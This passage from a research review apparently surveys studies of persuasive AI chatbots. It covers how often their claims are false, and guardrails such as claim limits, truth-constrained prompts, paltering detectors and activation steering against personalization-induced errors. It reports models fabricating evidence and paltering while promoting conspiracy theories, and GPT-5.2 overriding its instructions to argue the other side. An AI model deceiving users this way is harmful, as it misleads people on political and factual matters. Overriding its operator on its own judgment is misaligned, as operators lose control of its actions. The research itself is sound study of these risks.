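| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 → 22.3 | 82 → 72 | 1.5 → 6.2 | 10.5 → 15.5 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 → 10.9 | 90 → 84 | 0.3 → 1.7 | 8.5 → 10.4 |
| Grok 3 | 13.0 → 35.3 | 73 → 45 | 3.5 → 19.4 | 9.0 → 11.8 |

With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made 27.8 claims per conversation, of which 38%, or about 10.5, were inaccurate. With the other prompts, it made 9.4 claims per conversation, of which 22%, or about two, were inaccurate. Multiplying the number of claims by the inaccurate share gives only an estimate of the number of inaccurate claims, because the accuracy figures are averages across conversations.

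With the information prompt, this model made more than twice as many accurate claims (17.3, up from 7.4) but five times as many inaccurate ones. One plausible reason is that the prompt called for facts people were unlikely to know. Such facts are often obscure, and the WikiChat tests showed how unreliable a model's memory can be on obscure topics.

Differences in accuracy within one experiment are more dependable than the absolute levels. GPT-4.5's accuracy with the information prompt was 72% in the third experiment but 56% in the second.

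The researchers also estimated what a campaign could achieve by combining every method of increasing persuasion. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be most persuasive, based on the language model, prompt, training and tailoring used in each. These conversations moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30.0% (almost seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation had 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

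The 15.9 points are only slightly more than the 15.4 and 15.5 that the two best models in the table reached with the information prompt. A campaign could get most of the achievable persuasion, along with most of the falsehoods, by asking a good commercial model to argue with facts.

The paper's summary is a little too strong in stating that where these methods increased persuasiveness, they systematically decreased accuracy. In the third experiment, the reward model made commercial models 0.8 points more persuasive without a significant change in accuracy. Among open models that the researchers trained for conversation in the same way, larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate.

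### Whether false claims persuade

False claims could be making the chatbots more persuasive, since a model can invent a statistic that fits its argument perfectly. They could also be a by-product of making many claims, as a model runs out of facts it knows well. In the first case, a guardrail that replaces false claims with true ones will make the chatbot less persuasive. In the second, it should have little effect on persuasiveness.

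All three pieces of evidence in the levers study favour the by-product explanation. In one test, the researchers explicitly told Llama 3.1-405B to use fabricated information. Its persuasive effect was 0.7 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, a difference that could be due to chance.

This was a weak test of a chatbot that lies freely, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Models with the information prompt averaged about nine claims per conversation in that experiment, so that is roughly one extra inaccurate claim in every four conversations.

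The second piece of evidence is a regression, which compares the average persuasive effect of the different conditions while separating the total number of claims from the number of inaccurate ones:

persuasive effect = a + b × all claims + c × inaccurate claims

Here an accurate claim adds b points and an inaccurate one adds b + c. In the third experiment, b was 0.31 and c was −0.30, so an accurate claim was associated with about a third of a point of persuasion and an inaccurate one with almost none. In the second, c was also negative but could have been zero. c was not significantly positive in any experiment. The researchers randomised the models and prompts but not the truth of individual claims, so some conditions may have produced both more errors and weaker arguments.

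The third comes from fine-tuning, and it shows that a builder can make a persuasive chatbot more accurate without a measurable loss of persuasion. The researchers trained the Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment, which raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Many of those conversations came from GPT-4o, which was more accurate than the Llama models, so the Llama models may have learned some of its more reliable ways of arguing.

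### Voters in three countries

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) describes four experiments that tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. They covered the 2024 US presidential election, a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelics that same year, and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations lasted only three to five rounds, but about a third of their effect persisted for more than a month.

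In the main American result, reported by Bailey and Torres (2025) in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. This effect is much smaller than those on policy opinions in the levers study, as one would expect when most people already have firm views of both candidates.

Facts were again central to persuasion, and a model became much less persuasive when the researchers barred it from using them. In all three countries, models that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than models that argued for their opponents.

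Because of this imbalance, a guardrail that deletes false claims would remove more from the chatbots on the right, even if it applied the same rule to every campaign, and would leave them with less material for their arguments. Replacing the claims, as PersuaBot does, would reduce the disadvantage if the document store held enough good material for both sides. A company that provides chatbots to rival campaigns would need to measure accuracy separately for each, because one overall figure would hide the difference.

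### Limiting a chatbot to human speed

The levers study could only show that persuasion and the number of claims tend to rise together. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) went further in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* by limiting how much a chatbot could write.

They first compared unlimited chatbots with people, all arguing by text about ten British policy questions. The strongest human group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the questions, had paid time to research them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The chatbots, which used the information prompt, still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

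Forty-three of the debaters had two four-hour coaching sessions, in which they studied the chatbot that had beaten them, saw how much each of their conversations had changed the other person's opinion, and looked at what the chatbot would have written in their place. In the next round, the chatbot was still 4.1 points ahead.

The chatbot's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. The researchers then tested a version whose replies were about as long as the debaters' and just as slow. Its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of about 1.7.

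The limited chatbot made two-thirds fewer claims than the unlimited one and was about 30% less persuasive, with an effect of about 9.7 points compared with 13.8.

The limit affected more than the number of claims, because shorter messages also contain less explanation and a 92-second wait gives people time to think of objections. Participants rated the limited chatbot almost 12 points lower on the strength of its arguments and on how much they had learned, and about six points lower on how enjoyable it was to talk to. The coached debaters matched the limited chatbot with far fewer claims. Coaching had added 1.6 claims per conversation, a rise of 54%, which implies a total of about four and a half.

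An unlimited chatbot also raised more money than professional fundraisers. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the chatbot raised an extra 21 pence per person and the fundraisers an extra 7 pence. Neither effect was detectable four and a half months later. In the policy experiments, the chatbots' effect shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months.

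Participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that it had lied or made things up was only 0.05, so users can't be relied on to catch them.

The expert study and the levers study differ somewhat on whether false claims persuade. In the expert study, Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, whereas the regression in the levers study suggested that inaccurate claims added little or nothing. Neither study found that false claims work better than true ones, so replacing a false claim with a true one should not make a chatbot less persuasive. But if false claims persuade as well as true ones, deleting them without a replacement would make the chatbot less persuasive, which would fit the low persuasiveness ratings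 of the WikiChat design.

### A newer model with the same prompt

The models in the levers study date from 2025 or earlier. In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave a newer model, GPT-5.6-terra, the exact information prompt from that study. They used 60 of the study's political positions, chosen mainly because chatbots had argued them persuasively before, and scored its claims by the same procedure.

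The checker rated 95.7% of the 12,681 claims as accurate. In three-quarters of the conversations that contained any claims, every claim was rated accurate. The other 545 claims scored 50 or below, which the scoring rule counts as inaccurate, and more than half of them scored exactly 50. There was about one inaccurate claim in every three conversations, compared with more than ten per conversation for the March 2025 GPT-4o.

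The researchers point out that GPT-5.6-terra made 2.01 claims per message, almost three times the average in the levers study, and suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without the same loss of accuracy. But the levers study's average includes all the prompts that didn't ask for facts. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made 27.8 claims per conversation. If its conversations had the usual seven turns, it made about four claims per message, twice as many as GPT-5.6-terra.

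The August 2024 GPT-4o is a fairer comparison because it made 10.9 claims per conversation with this prompt, close to GPT-5.6-terra's count of about 8.5. Of these claims, 84% were accurate for GPT-4o and about 96% for GPT-5.6-terra. This is a large improvement, even allowing for the different issues and for a checker that searched the web a year later. The comparison doesn't show how accurate GPT-5.6-terra would be if it made 28 or 37 claims per conversation.

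The same experiment tested how much persuasion depends on people not knowing the chatbot's purpose. A label identifying the chatbot as AI made no meaningful difference. When people also read that it had instructions to change their opinion, and saw those instructions, the average shift in attitude fell from 12.6 points to 6.3. Accuracy was between 95% and 96% in every group, so less accurate claims don't explain the drop. Disclosing a chatbot's purpose may therefore reduce a campaign's persuasiveness more than keeping the chatbot's claims accurate does.

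### Limiting volume as a guardrail

Limiting the number of claims a model makes requires no document store and reduces the number of false ones even if the model's accuracy stays the same. Accuracy may also improve, because the extra claims tend to be the least accurate. With the information prompt, the March 2025 GPT-4o made 18.4 more claims per conversation than with the other prompts, and about 8.5 of these (46%) were inaccurate, compared with 22% of the claims it made with the other prompts. However, a user who wanted to learn about the issue would also lose the ten or so additional claims that were accurate.

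A moderate limit on the number of claims would probably reduce persuasion only a little. In the debunking experiments, cutting claims by about a third did not measurably reduce persuasion. In the expert study, persuasion rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of claims, so the proportion removed matters more than the number. If cutting 37 claims to 12 lowers persuasion by 4.2 points, cutting them by a third should lower it by about 1.5.

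Enforcing a limit is harder than it looks, because models follow instructions about length only loosely. The researchers in the expert study had to correct for this by giving the chatbot a new target each day:

target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

E is the debaters' average message length, M is the chatbot's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already complete. If the debaters average 51 words and the chatbot has averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, the new target is (51 − 30) ÷ 0.5, or 42 words. That would bring the chatbot's final average down to 51.

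That is good enough for an experiment, but it lets individual conversations run far over the limit. A campaign chatbot would need software that counts the claims in its drafts and sends back any that exceed the limit to be shortened. The limit should also apply to the whole conversation, because otherwise a user who sends many messages could receive dozens of claims.

Limiting the number of claims also makes other guardrails cheaper. At WikiChat's 2023 price of 19.6 cents per claim, checking 37 claims would cost $7.25 and checking 12 would cost $2.35. Current prices may be very different, but the saving would still be about two-thirds if each claim costs the same to check.

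Limiting the number of claims improves accuracy much less than using a better model. Twelve claims at 62% accuracy include between four and five false ones, while 37 claims at 96% accuracy include only one or two. Even among the older models, GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the March 2025 GPT-4o and made about four fewer inaccurate claims per conversation. A limit also doesn't prevent paltering, because a chatbot that can state only a few facts may choose the most one-sided ones.

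A campaign has little reason to accept a strict limit voluntarily. A developer could build one into its commercial service, but campaigns can also run open models on their own computers, where that limit would not apply. With the reward model, the small Llama model in the levers study was about as persuasive as a leading commercial model of 2024.

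## Telling a persuader to use only true claims: the conspiracy experiments

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt telling a model to use only true claims, even though the model often had to argue for something false. The July 2026 version covers four experiments with 3,996 Americans. This kind of prompt is about the easiest guardrail to add because it needs no document store, claim check or extra model runs, but the levers study did not test it.

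### Arguing for and against the same theories

Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a model that argued either for or against the theory, and asked them to rate their belief again after the conversation. The researchers chose undecided people because believers and sceptics differ in many other ways, which would have made it hard to compare the effects of arguing for and against a theory. A model with search access rated the accuracy of 91% of the theories below 40 out of 100, and 2% at 60 or above.

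There was no control group, because earlier experiments of this kind had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated subject. The results are therefore before-and-after changes.

Standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive when raising belief in conspiracy theories as when lowering it. So was a version without safeguards, which raised belief by 13.6 points and lowered it by 12.1. OpenAI's safeguards did little to stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories. When instructed to promote them, it tried to do so in 97% of conversations, according to an automated rating of its first reply.

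In the experiment without safeguards, large changes in belief were more common among people who heard the case against their theory, which the averages don't show. Of these people, 16% moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. Arguing for a theory persuaded many people that it might have some truth to it, while a smaller number largely abandoned their theory after hearing the case against it.

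The prompts in these experiments explicitly allowed the model to lie and invent evidence, whichever side it took. Standard GPT-4o did so much more when it argued for a conspiracy theory. Its claims had an average accuracy rating of 67.5 out of 100 when it argued for a theory and 87.0 when it argued against one.

### What the truth-constrained prompt changed

The third experiment, with 818 people, used standard GPT-4o again but withdrew the permission to lie. The new prompt told the model to use every persuasive tool "without lying or inventing evidence". It required "accurate and truthful arguments" even when the model had to argue for a conspiracy that never happened, and told it to aim for both accuracy and persuasion.

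| Measure | For the theory: lying allowed | For the theory: truth-constrained | Against the theory: lying allowed | Against the theory: truth-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in belief (points) | +11.9 | +4.6 | −12.9 | −11.0 |
| Average claim rating (0 to 100) | 67.5 | 85.6 | 87.0 | 89.9 |
| Claims rated below 40 (%) | 22.8 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

The instruction to use only true claims made the model about 60% less effective at promoting a conspiracy theory. The model remained almost as effective at arguing against one, and the small drop could easily be due to chance. An honest debunker can therefore add the instruction with little or no loss of persuasiveness.

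In both experiments, the model made about 12 checkable claims per conversation that bore on the theory, so making fewer claims doesn't explain its improved accuracy. When it argued for a theory, roughly three of these claims rated below 40 without the constraint, and fewer than one did with it. The instruction could work only because GPT-4o can often identify which of its claims are false.

The size of the improvement may not carry over to other chatbots, because the experiment compared a prompt that forbids lying with one that permits it, and most builders' prompts probably do neither. The 2024 debunking chatbot was almost always accurate without an instruction about accuracy, though it was usually arguing for the true side. The two-prompt experiment also can't show whether tailoring arguments to the participant makes the instruction against lying less effective, since every conversation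 addressed the participant's own theory.

### Two reasons belief rose less

One reason is that the model didn't try to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was instructed to. The researchers read 60 of these conversations and found that the model often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in the conversations where the model didn't comply.

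The other reason is that the model was less persuasive when it did comply. It kept about 64% of the effect it had when it was free to lie, or roughly 7.6 points. Together, the two kinds of conversation give:

0.852 × 7.6 + 0.148 × (−14.4) ≈ 4.3

This is close to the measured rise of 4.6. Costello and colleagues attribute the constraint's success largely to non-compliance, but this arithmetic suggests that weaker persuasion mattered about as much. The split is rough, partly because the model probably abandoned the theories that were hardest to defend.

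The two mechanisms may not both work on every topic. The model can abandon a false case only if it identifies the case as false, which is less likely with a recent event. Many political positions are neither true nor false.

The researchers also compared the two directions using only theories that the constrained model would argue both for and against. Arguing against a theory still moved people 3.1 points further than arguing for it, but the 95% confidence interval was 0.1 to 6.1, so the real advantage could be tiny.

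### How true claims support a false conclusion

Even with the constraint, the model increased people's belief in theories that were mostly false. Its remaining false claims may explain some of this, but the researchers think it was also paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. In each experiment, they took the conversations in which the model argued for the theory and examined the quarter with the most accurate claims on average. Belief rose by 5.1 points in the truth-constrained group and by 11.5 in the standard GPT-4o group, about the same as in all conversations arguing for the theory. Paltering is a likely explanation but not a proven one, because some of these conversations may still have contained falsehoods and the researchers did not count cases of paltering.

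Here is an invented example. A truth-constrained model has to argue that NASA staged the first Moon landing, and its reply makes these four claims:

| Claim | Rating | What the reply leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| NASA no longer has the original tapes of the Apollo 11 moonwalk and probably erased them. | 100 | Recordings of the live television broadcast survive. |
| The sky in the Apollo 11 astronauts' photographs of the surface has no visible stars. | 100 | The cameras were set for bright sunlit ground, so the exposures were too short to capture stars. |
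| The flag moves in the footage, although the Moon has almost no air. | 100 | The astronauts were moving the pole. |
| Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. | 100 | Five more crews landed after Apollo 11, before the programme ended. |

All four claims in the reply are true, so it gets an average rating of 100 and 100% accuracy under the above-50 rule, even though its conclusion is false. Neither retrieval nor a claim check like WikiChat's or PersuaBot's would help, because reliable documents support every claim.

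Human writers do this too. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) describes how a conservative German newspaper covered a poll about the public broadcaster ARD. The newspaper reported that only half of respondents thought ARD's programmes were politically balanced and that 22% thought they leaned left. It left out the 19% who thought ARD was conservative, so readers could easily conclude that the public sees a left-wing bias.

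Costello and colleagues distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of the conclusion. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, explains that logic alone can't close the gap between the two because readers infer more than a text strictly states. It also warns that splitting a text into claims, the first step of claim-level scoring, may preserve the truth of each statement but lose what the text implied.

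Paltering can do more harm than unverified claims. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied a simulated shop where the assistant knew product details that the buyer could not see. After the researchers trained small Llama models to satisfy users, paltering was associated with a loss of 0.89 on their measure of how well the purchase served the buyer, compared with 0.53 for unverified claims. A guardrail that leads a model to palter instead of fabricate may therefore not make users safer, although in the conspiracy experiments the constrained model did mislead people less.

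### Detecting text that is true but misleading

The simplest way to look for paltering is to ask a language model whether a text misleads. Liang and colleagues had OpenAI's o3-mini look for paltering and three other kinds of empty or misleading language, and it matched the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases. But the majority view is an unreliable standard for testing a checker, because the raters agreed with one another little more than they would by chance, scoring between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

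Such a checker can also flag many true claims. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) used GPT-5.4 mini to score how misleading claims were and compared the scores with PolitiFact's verdicts. The model caught more than 90% of the false or mostly false claims, but it also flagged between a third and a half of the true or mostly true ones, depending on the cut-off. A guardrail that deleted everything it flagged would remove much of an honest persuader's material.

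Asking for two verdicts would at least separate paltering (misleading with true statements) from falsehood. *Fact-check?* (2026) does this in its prompt for checking social media posts. The first verdict is on whether the central claim is true, and missing context doesn't count against it. The second is stricter and can be "mixed" if the post is accurate but materially misleading in context. A builder could apply the same two verdicts to a chatbot's whole reply.

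A more systematic method starts from the facts a reply could have included. Cai, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *DECOR*, do this in three steps:

1. A model splits the information available to the chatbot into single facts and gives each a weight (w) from 1 for background to 3 for a fact that could change the conclusion.
2. A model scores how the reply treats each fact, from 0 for no fault to 1 for a severe one. It gives separate scores for omission, distortion, changing the subject and vagueness.
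3. The system averages the four scores to get one figure (m) for each fact, then combines the facts:

deception index = sum of (w × m) ÷ sum of w

In the Moon example, suppose the chatbot had all eight facts in the table. The four it used each have a weight of 2, and the four it left out each have a weight of 3. It reported the first four faithfully, so their m is 0. Each omitted fact scores 1 for omission and 0 for the other faults, so its m is 0.25. The index is (4 × 3 × 0.25) ÷ (4 × 2 + 4 × 3), or 0.15. A reply that included all eight facts clearly and accurately would score 0, while claim-level scoring would give both replies full marks.

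To test DECOR, two experts labelled 600 replies as deceptive or honest. With GPT-4o as the checker, DECOR scored 0.935 on AUROC, where guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect checker 1. Asking GPT-4o directly whether a reply was deceptive scored 0.899. Using Claude Opus 4.6 as the checker raised DECOR's score to 0.974.

On conversations of up to ten rounds, the score dropped to 0.654. This figure is imprecise because the test had only 47 conversations, but persuasive chatbots work through conversation, and a builder couldn't rely on a detector this weak. Both tests also included replies that distorted or fabricated facts. Of the four kinds of fault, these two mattered most to DECOR's performance, so its results may overstate how well it detects misleading replies that contain only true claims.

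DECOR also requires information about what the chatbot left out. A document store provides a list of facts to compare, but if it holds only promotional material, as PersuaBot's did in its charity task, the list will lack the inconvenient facts too. A model arguing from memory has no list at all. *Latent Causal Void* (2026) describes a way around this for news articles, in which the system retrieves related reports and uses them to write out the missing fact. A persuasive chatbot could do something similar by searching for the best evidence against its own conclusion and checking whether its reply mentions that evidence.

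Putting that evidence in the prompt may also help. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 versions of language models six facts about a decision, three favourable and three unfavourable, and asked for a short summary. The system prompt was either neutral or gave the model an institution's goal, such as increasing enrolment. Across 160 scenarios, the goal hardly affected which facts the models included. Even the most biased model dropped the equivalent of one extra unfavourable fact in about every eleven summaries.

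The goal had more effect on order and wording. With one DeepSeek model, the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came first rose by 17 percentage points. All 12 versions also worded the facts to suit the goal, for example by calling a maximum cost of $8,900 "just $8,900". Giannouris and colleagues did not test whether these changes misled readers. Six facts in a prompt are also much easier to treat fairly than everything a model could draw on in an open argument.

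### GPT-5.2 and refusal as a guardrail

The fourth conspiracy experiment, with 1,272 people, used four newer models with their default safeguards. The prompt again allowed the models to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the researchers told each model to argue for a theory.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory (%) | False claims (%) | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
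| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97 | 40.7 | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94 | 82.1 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88 | 88.6 | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21 | 3.6 | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of these conversations and declined the task in 15.6%. The paper's summary says that the model "almost entirely refused" to promote conspiracies, which is too strong because it still tried to promote them about one time in five. On average, the model lowered belief by 14 points, although its instructions were to raise it.

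Among the other three models, those that made a larger share of false claims did not have larger effects. Claude made the fewest false claims and raised belief the most, though its lead over Grok could be due to chance. Like the levers study, this result suggests that a persuader gains little from lying itself.

Unlike the truth-constrained prompt, refusal comes from the model itself, so an operator can't remove it by deleting a sentence. But it works only if the model judges correctly what is true. In the Charlie Kirk experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro told 34 people that Kirk was still alive. A model that makes this kind of mistake and also overrides its operator could argue people out of a true belief. Web search would reduce that risk for recent events, if the model uses it.

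Refusal also depends on the task. GPT-5.6-terra, a later OpenAI model, readily argued for political positions in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Because the Moon landing was real, a model can reasonably refuse to argue that it was fake. That reason doesn't apply to a campaign for a flat tax, even if the campaign's chatbot chooses its facts selectively.

### Who controls the prompt

The truth constraint protects users from false claims that the operator didn't intend. It doesn't protect them from a dishonest operator, who writes the system prompt and can leave the constraint out or give the model permission to lie, as the researchers did in the other three experiments.

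Commercial chatbots can behave very differently when nobody has told them to mislead. In NPR's test, they debunked foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time when users asked about it. Such results are weak evidence of what the same companies' models would do for an operator who wanted to spread the propaganda.

An operator can also cause paltering without asking for deception. When Liang and colleagues added a political viewpoint to prompts about political opinions, the share of Llama 3.3 70B's replies that paltered rose from 0% to 19%. The JANUS scenarios also used ordinary goals, and the researchers excluded any that explicitly called for deception. A builder with honest intentions should therefore test the finished prompt for slanted replies as well as false claims.

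The developer can train the model to be harder to misuse, as GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests, or monitor how operators use it. Like a limit on the number of claims, these measures would do little about an open model that an operator runs and can alter.

Users can't change the prompt, but a warning can tell them what it might contain. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) tested a short notice explaining that operators can prompt models to persuade and that models may present information selectively. A more specific version also told people which side the model was instructed to argue. Unlike a fact-check, such a warning applies to misleading uses of true claims as much as to lies, but a dishonest operator is unlikely to display it.

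### Correcting a belief after the deception

After the conversations that promoted a theory, the researchers told participants that the model had misled them. A second AI conversation then rebutted the false claims. Among people who had talked to standard GPT-4o, belief fell by 15.4 points, ending 3.2 points below its level before the first conversation. In the experiment without safeguards, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below its initial level.

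One participant was unsure whether the government used aircraft trails to control people's behaviour and began with a belief score of 49. GPT-4o invented evidence for the theory, and the score rose to 99. After the correction, it dropped to 10.

These were unusually good conditions for a correction. The correction came immediately, the participants learned that they had been deceived, and the correcting model could read the whole earlier conversation, including the instructions to mislead. Someone misled by a campaign's chatbot would probably have none of these advantages.

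People do not seem to work out for themselves whether an AI assistant is reliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed a series of questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. When they were told the right answer after each conversation, they came to follow the assistant 67% of the time if it had always been right and 21% of the time if it had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the always-wrong assistant still persuaded participants 48% of the time, and the always-right one did no better, at 38%.

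Being misled can increase trust in AI. In the conspiracy experiment without safeguards, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale among people who heard the case for their theory, and by 0.37 among those who heard the case against it. Across the four experiments, people who trusted AI more were also easier to persuade in either direction. An uncorrected deception could therefore make people easier to deceive again, although the researchers did not test this.

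Correcting paltering is harder than correcting lies, because there may be no false claim to rebut. The correction has to supply the missing context, such as the surviving recordings of the Moon landing. Belief also fell considerably after the correction in the truth-constrained experiment, which suggests that supplying context can work.

### What people would post

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it publicly. The researchers counted a rating above 50 as willingness to share, but nobody actually posted anything.

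Arguing against people's theories reduced the share who would post in support of them by 23.9 percentage points and raised the share who would post against them by 22.2. When the models were meant to argue for a theory, the share who would post in support rose by 8.8 points with Claude, 8.5 with Grok and 4.1 with Gemini, but none of these increases was statistically significant. That share fell by 20.8 points with GPT-5.2, which mostly argued against the theory instead.

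When the models followed their instructions, arguing against a conspiracy theory shifted people's posts about three times as much as arguing for one. The gap was just as large among people whose own belief had not moved towards the chatbot's side. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share in public, where spreading something false could damage their reputation.

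This caution may limit how far a deceptive chatbot's claims spread, but the experiment does not show that the spread would be negligible. The increases for Claude and Grok narrowly missed statistical significance, and a larger sample might well confirm them.

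## Stored user history: when personalization makes a model's facts wrong

In the conspiracy experiments, the chatbot could tailor its arguments only to what a participant had written for the study. Commercial assistants also use what a person told them weeks or months ago. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in May 2026, it promised more accurate and more personalized answers, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). These aims can conflict, because adding information about a user can make a model's correct answer wrong.

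### How an old conversation reaches a new answer

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so separate software stores information about the user. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes how this software works. It extracts short notes from a conversation, such as "User is vegetarian". When the user returns, it retrieves notes that seem relevant and inserts them into the prompt with the new question.

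*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked system prompts which suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually load a fixed set of notes about the user at the start of every conversation, instead of searching for relevant ones. The model may then receive a question about chemistry along with a note about the user's divorce.

### Errors that history causes

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call one kind of error a personalization-induced hallucination. This is a wrong answer that a model gives with a user's history in view and would not give without it. As a formula:

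H(x, u) = 1 if A(x, u) ≠ g and A(x) = g; otherwise H(x, u) = 0

Here x is the question, u is the user's history and g is the correct answer. A(x, u) is the model's most probable answer with the history, and A(x) is its most probable answer without it.

Take an invented case. A user asks where the director of the film *Alien* was born. The director is Ridley Scott, who was born in South Shields, England. In earlier chats, the user often discussed James Cameron, who directed the sequel, *Aliens*, and planned a trip to Cameron's birthplace, Kapuskasing in Canada. Suppose the model gives the two towns these probabilities:

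| Prompt | South Shields | Kapuskasing |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 60% | 15% |
| Question with history | 30% | 55% |

The model's answer changes from right to wrong, so H = 1. If it had also answered "Kapuskasing" without the history, H would be 0, because the history would not have caused the mistake. Researchers therefore have to ask every question twice, with and without the history, to count these hallucinations.

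The formula does not count cases where stored history helps. Bensal and colleagues took science questions that a model had got wrong and stored the user's correct belief about them. The model then switched to the right answer about 40% of the time.

### PFQABench and its low scores

Sun and colleagues built a benchmark called PFQABench from the chat histories of 500 users, with about 100 conversations each. Half of its 1,000 questions are personal questions that require the user's history, and half are factual questions whose answers should be the same for everyone. Many of the factual questions need two steps, like the one about *Alien*.

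The researchers tested three small open models with four ways of supplying the history. One retrieved relevant passages from old chats, and the other three used a profile or summary. The table shows the percentage of factual questions that each model answered correctly.

| What the model received | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages (RAG) | 8.8 | 40.4 | 30.0 |
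| A profile summary (PAG) | 17.2 | 27.6 | 24.0 |
| A profile based on differences from other users (DPL) | 12.0 | 33.6 | 36.8 |
| A summary updated in stages (LLM-TRSR) | 17.6 | 17.6 | 25.6 |

With retrieved passages, the factual scores of all three models fell as the researchers included more of the user's history.

These scores don't measure how often personalization caused hallucinations, because the main results include no scores without history. Small models might miss many two-step questions anyway. But when the researchers cancelled the effect of the history inside the model, as described below, most scores rose to about 80%, so the models could probably have answered most of the questions without the history.

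The scores also don't show how common the problem is in everyday use, because the researchers chose the kind of question they expected history to disrupt. For each past conversation, software found the ten most similar questions in a large collection. It then ranked each user's candidates by how often they came up and how closely they matched a conversation, and the researchers drew one question from the top 100. They didn't select questions based on whether a model had got them wrong, but a score of 8.8% still doesn't mean that a personalized assistant gets 91% of ordinary questions wrong. The selection may be more realistic for persuasive chatbots, since people often return to the political issues or theories they care about.

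Another problem is that the prompt for retrieved passages included the instruction to answer "based on the relevant chat history", although the researchers had picked factual questions that the history could not answer. A model that followed this instruction might reply that the chats do not mention Ridley Scott's birthplace. The automated judge marked any reply without the correct answer as wrong, so the scores do not distinguish false answers from honest replies that the history lacks the answer.

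### What model "students" learned

Sun and colleagues also simulated how such errors might affect a learner. Two small Llama models played students, and four larger models played teachers. The researchers chose 100 factual questions from PFQABench that the students could not answer alone. The student asked follow-up questions until it had no more, then answered the original question.

Students were 10.5% less accurate on average when the teacher had a user's history in its prompt. The difference was statistically significant, but the history may not have caused all of it. The standard teacher was told to be factual and explain the answer in detail, step by step, as if to a beginner, while the personalized teacher was told to answer concisely from the chat history. A short answer would probably teach less even if the history did no harm. A fairer experiment would give both teachers the same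 instructions and change only the history.

The students were also language models with one or three billion parameters, so the experiment can't show whether people would learn less. A person might notice an odd reference to an old conversation or look the answer up elsewhere.

### Correcting the model's internal activations

Sun and colleagues' remedy, Factuality-Preserving Personalized Steering (FPPS), changes a model's internal activations while the model writes. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. FPPS works on one layer, in three steps.

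**Find the layer.** The researchers measured how much the history changed each layer's perplexity for the correct answer. Perplexity is lower when the model gives the answer's words higher probabilities. For a one-word answer it is 1 divided by the word's probability, so a probability of 50% gives a perplexity of 2, and 20% gives 5. The measure was:

change = |perplexity with history − perplexity without| ÷ perplexity with history

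If user history lowers the probability from 50% to 20%, the change is 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The researchers looked for a layer with large changes both on factual questions that the model got wrong because of the history and on personal questions that it could answer only with the history. In Llama 3.1 8B, they chose layer 25.

Developers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, to estimate the probability p that a user's stored history is distorting the model's facts.

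**Adjust the activations.** Let h be the layer's activations with the history in the prompt, and v the shift that the history causes, which is h minus the activations without the history. A third quantity, s, points from personal answers towards factual ones. It is the average activations for factual questions answered correctly without history, minus the average for personal questions answered correctly only with it. The three versions of FPPS replace h with:

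- **Hard:** h − v if p ≥ τ; otherwise h
- **Soft:** h + γ(p − 0.5)s
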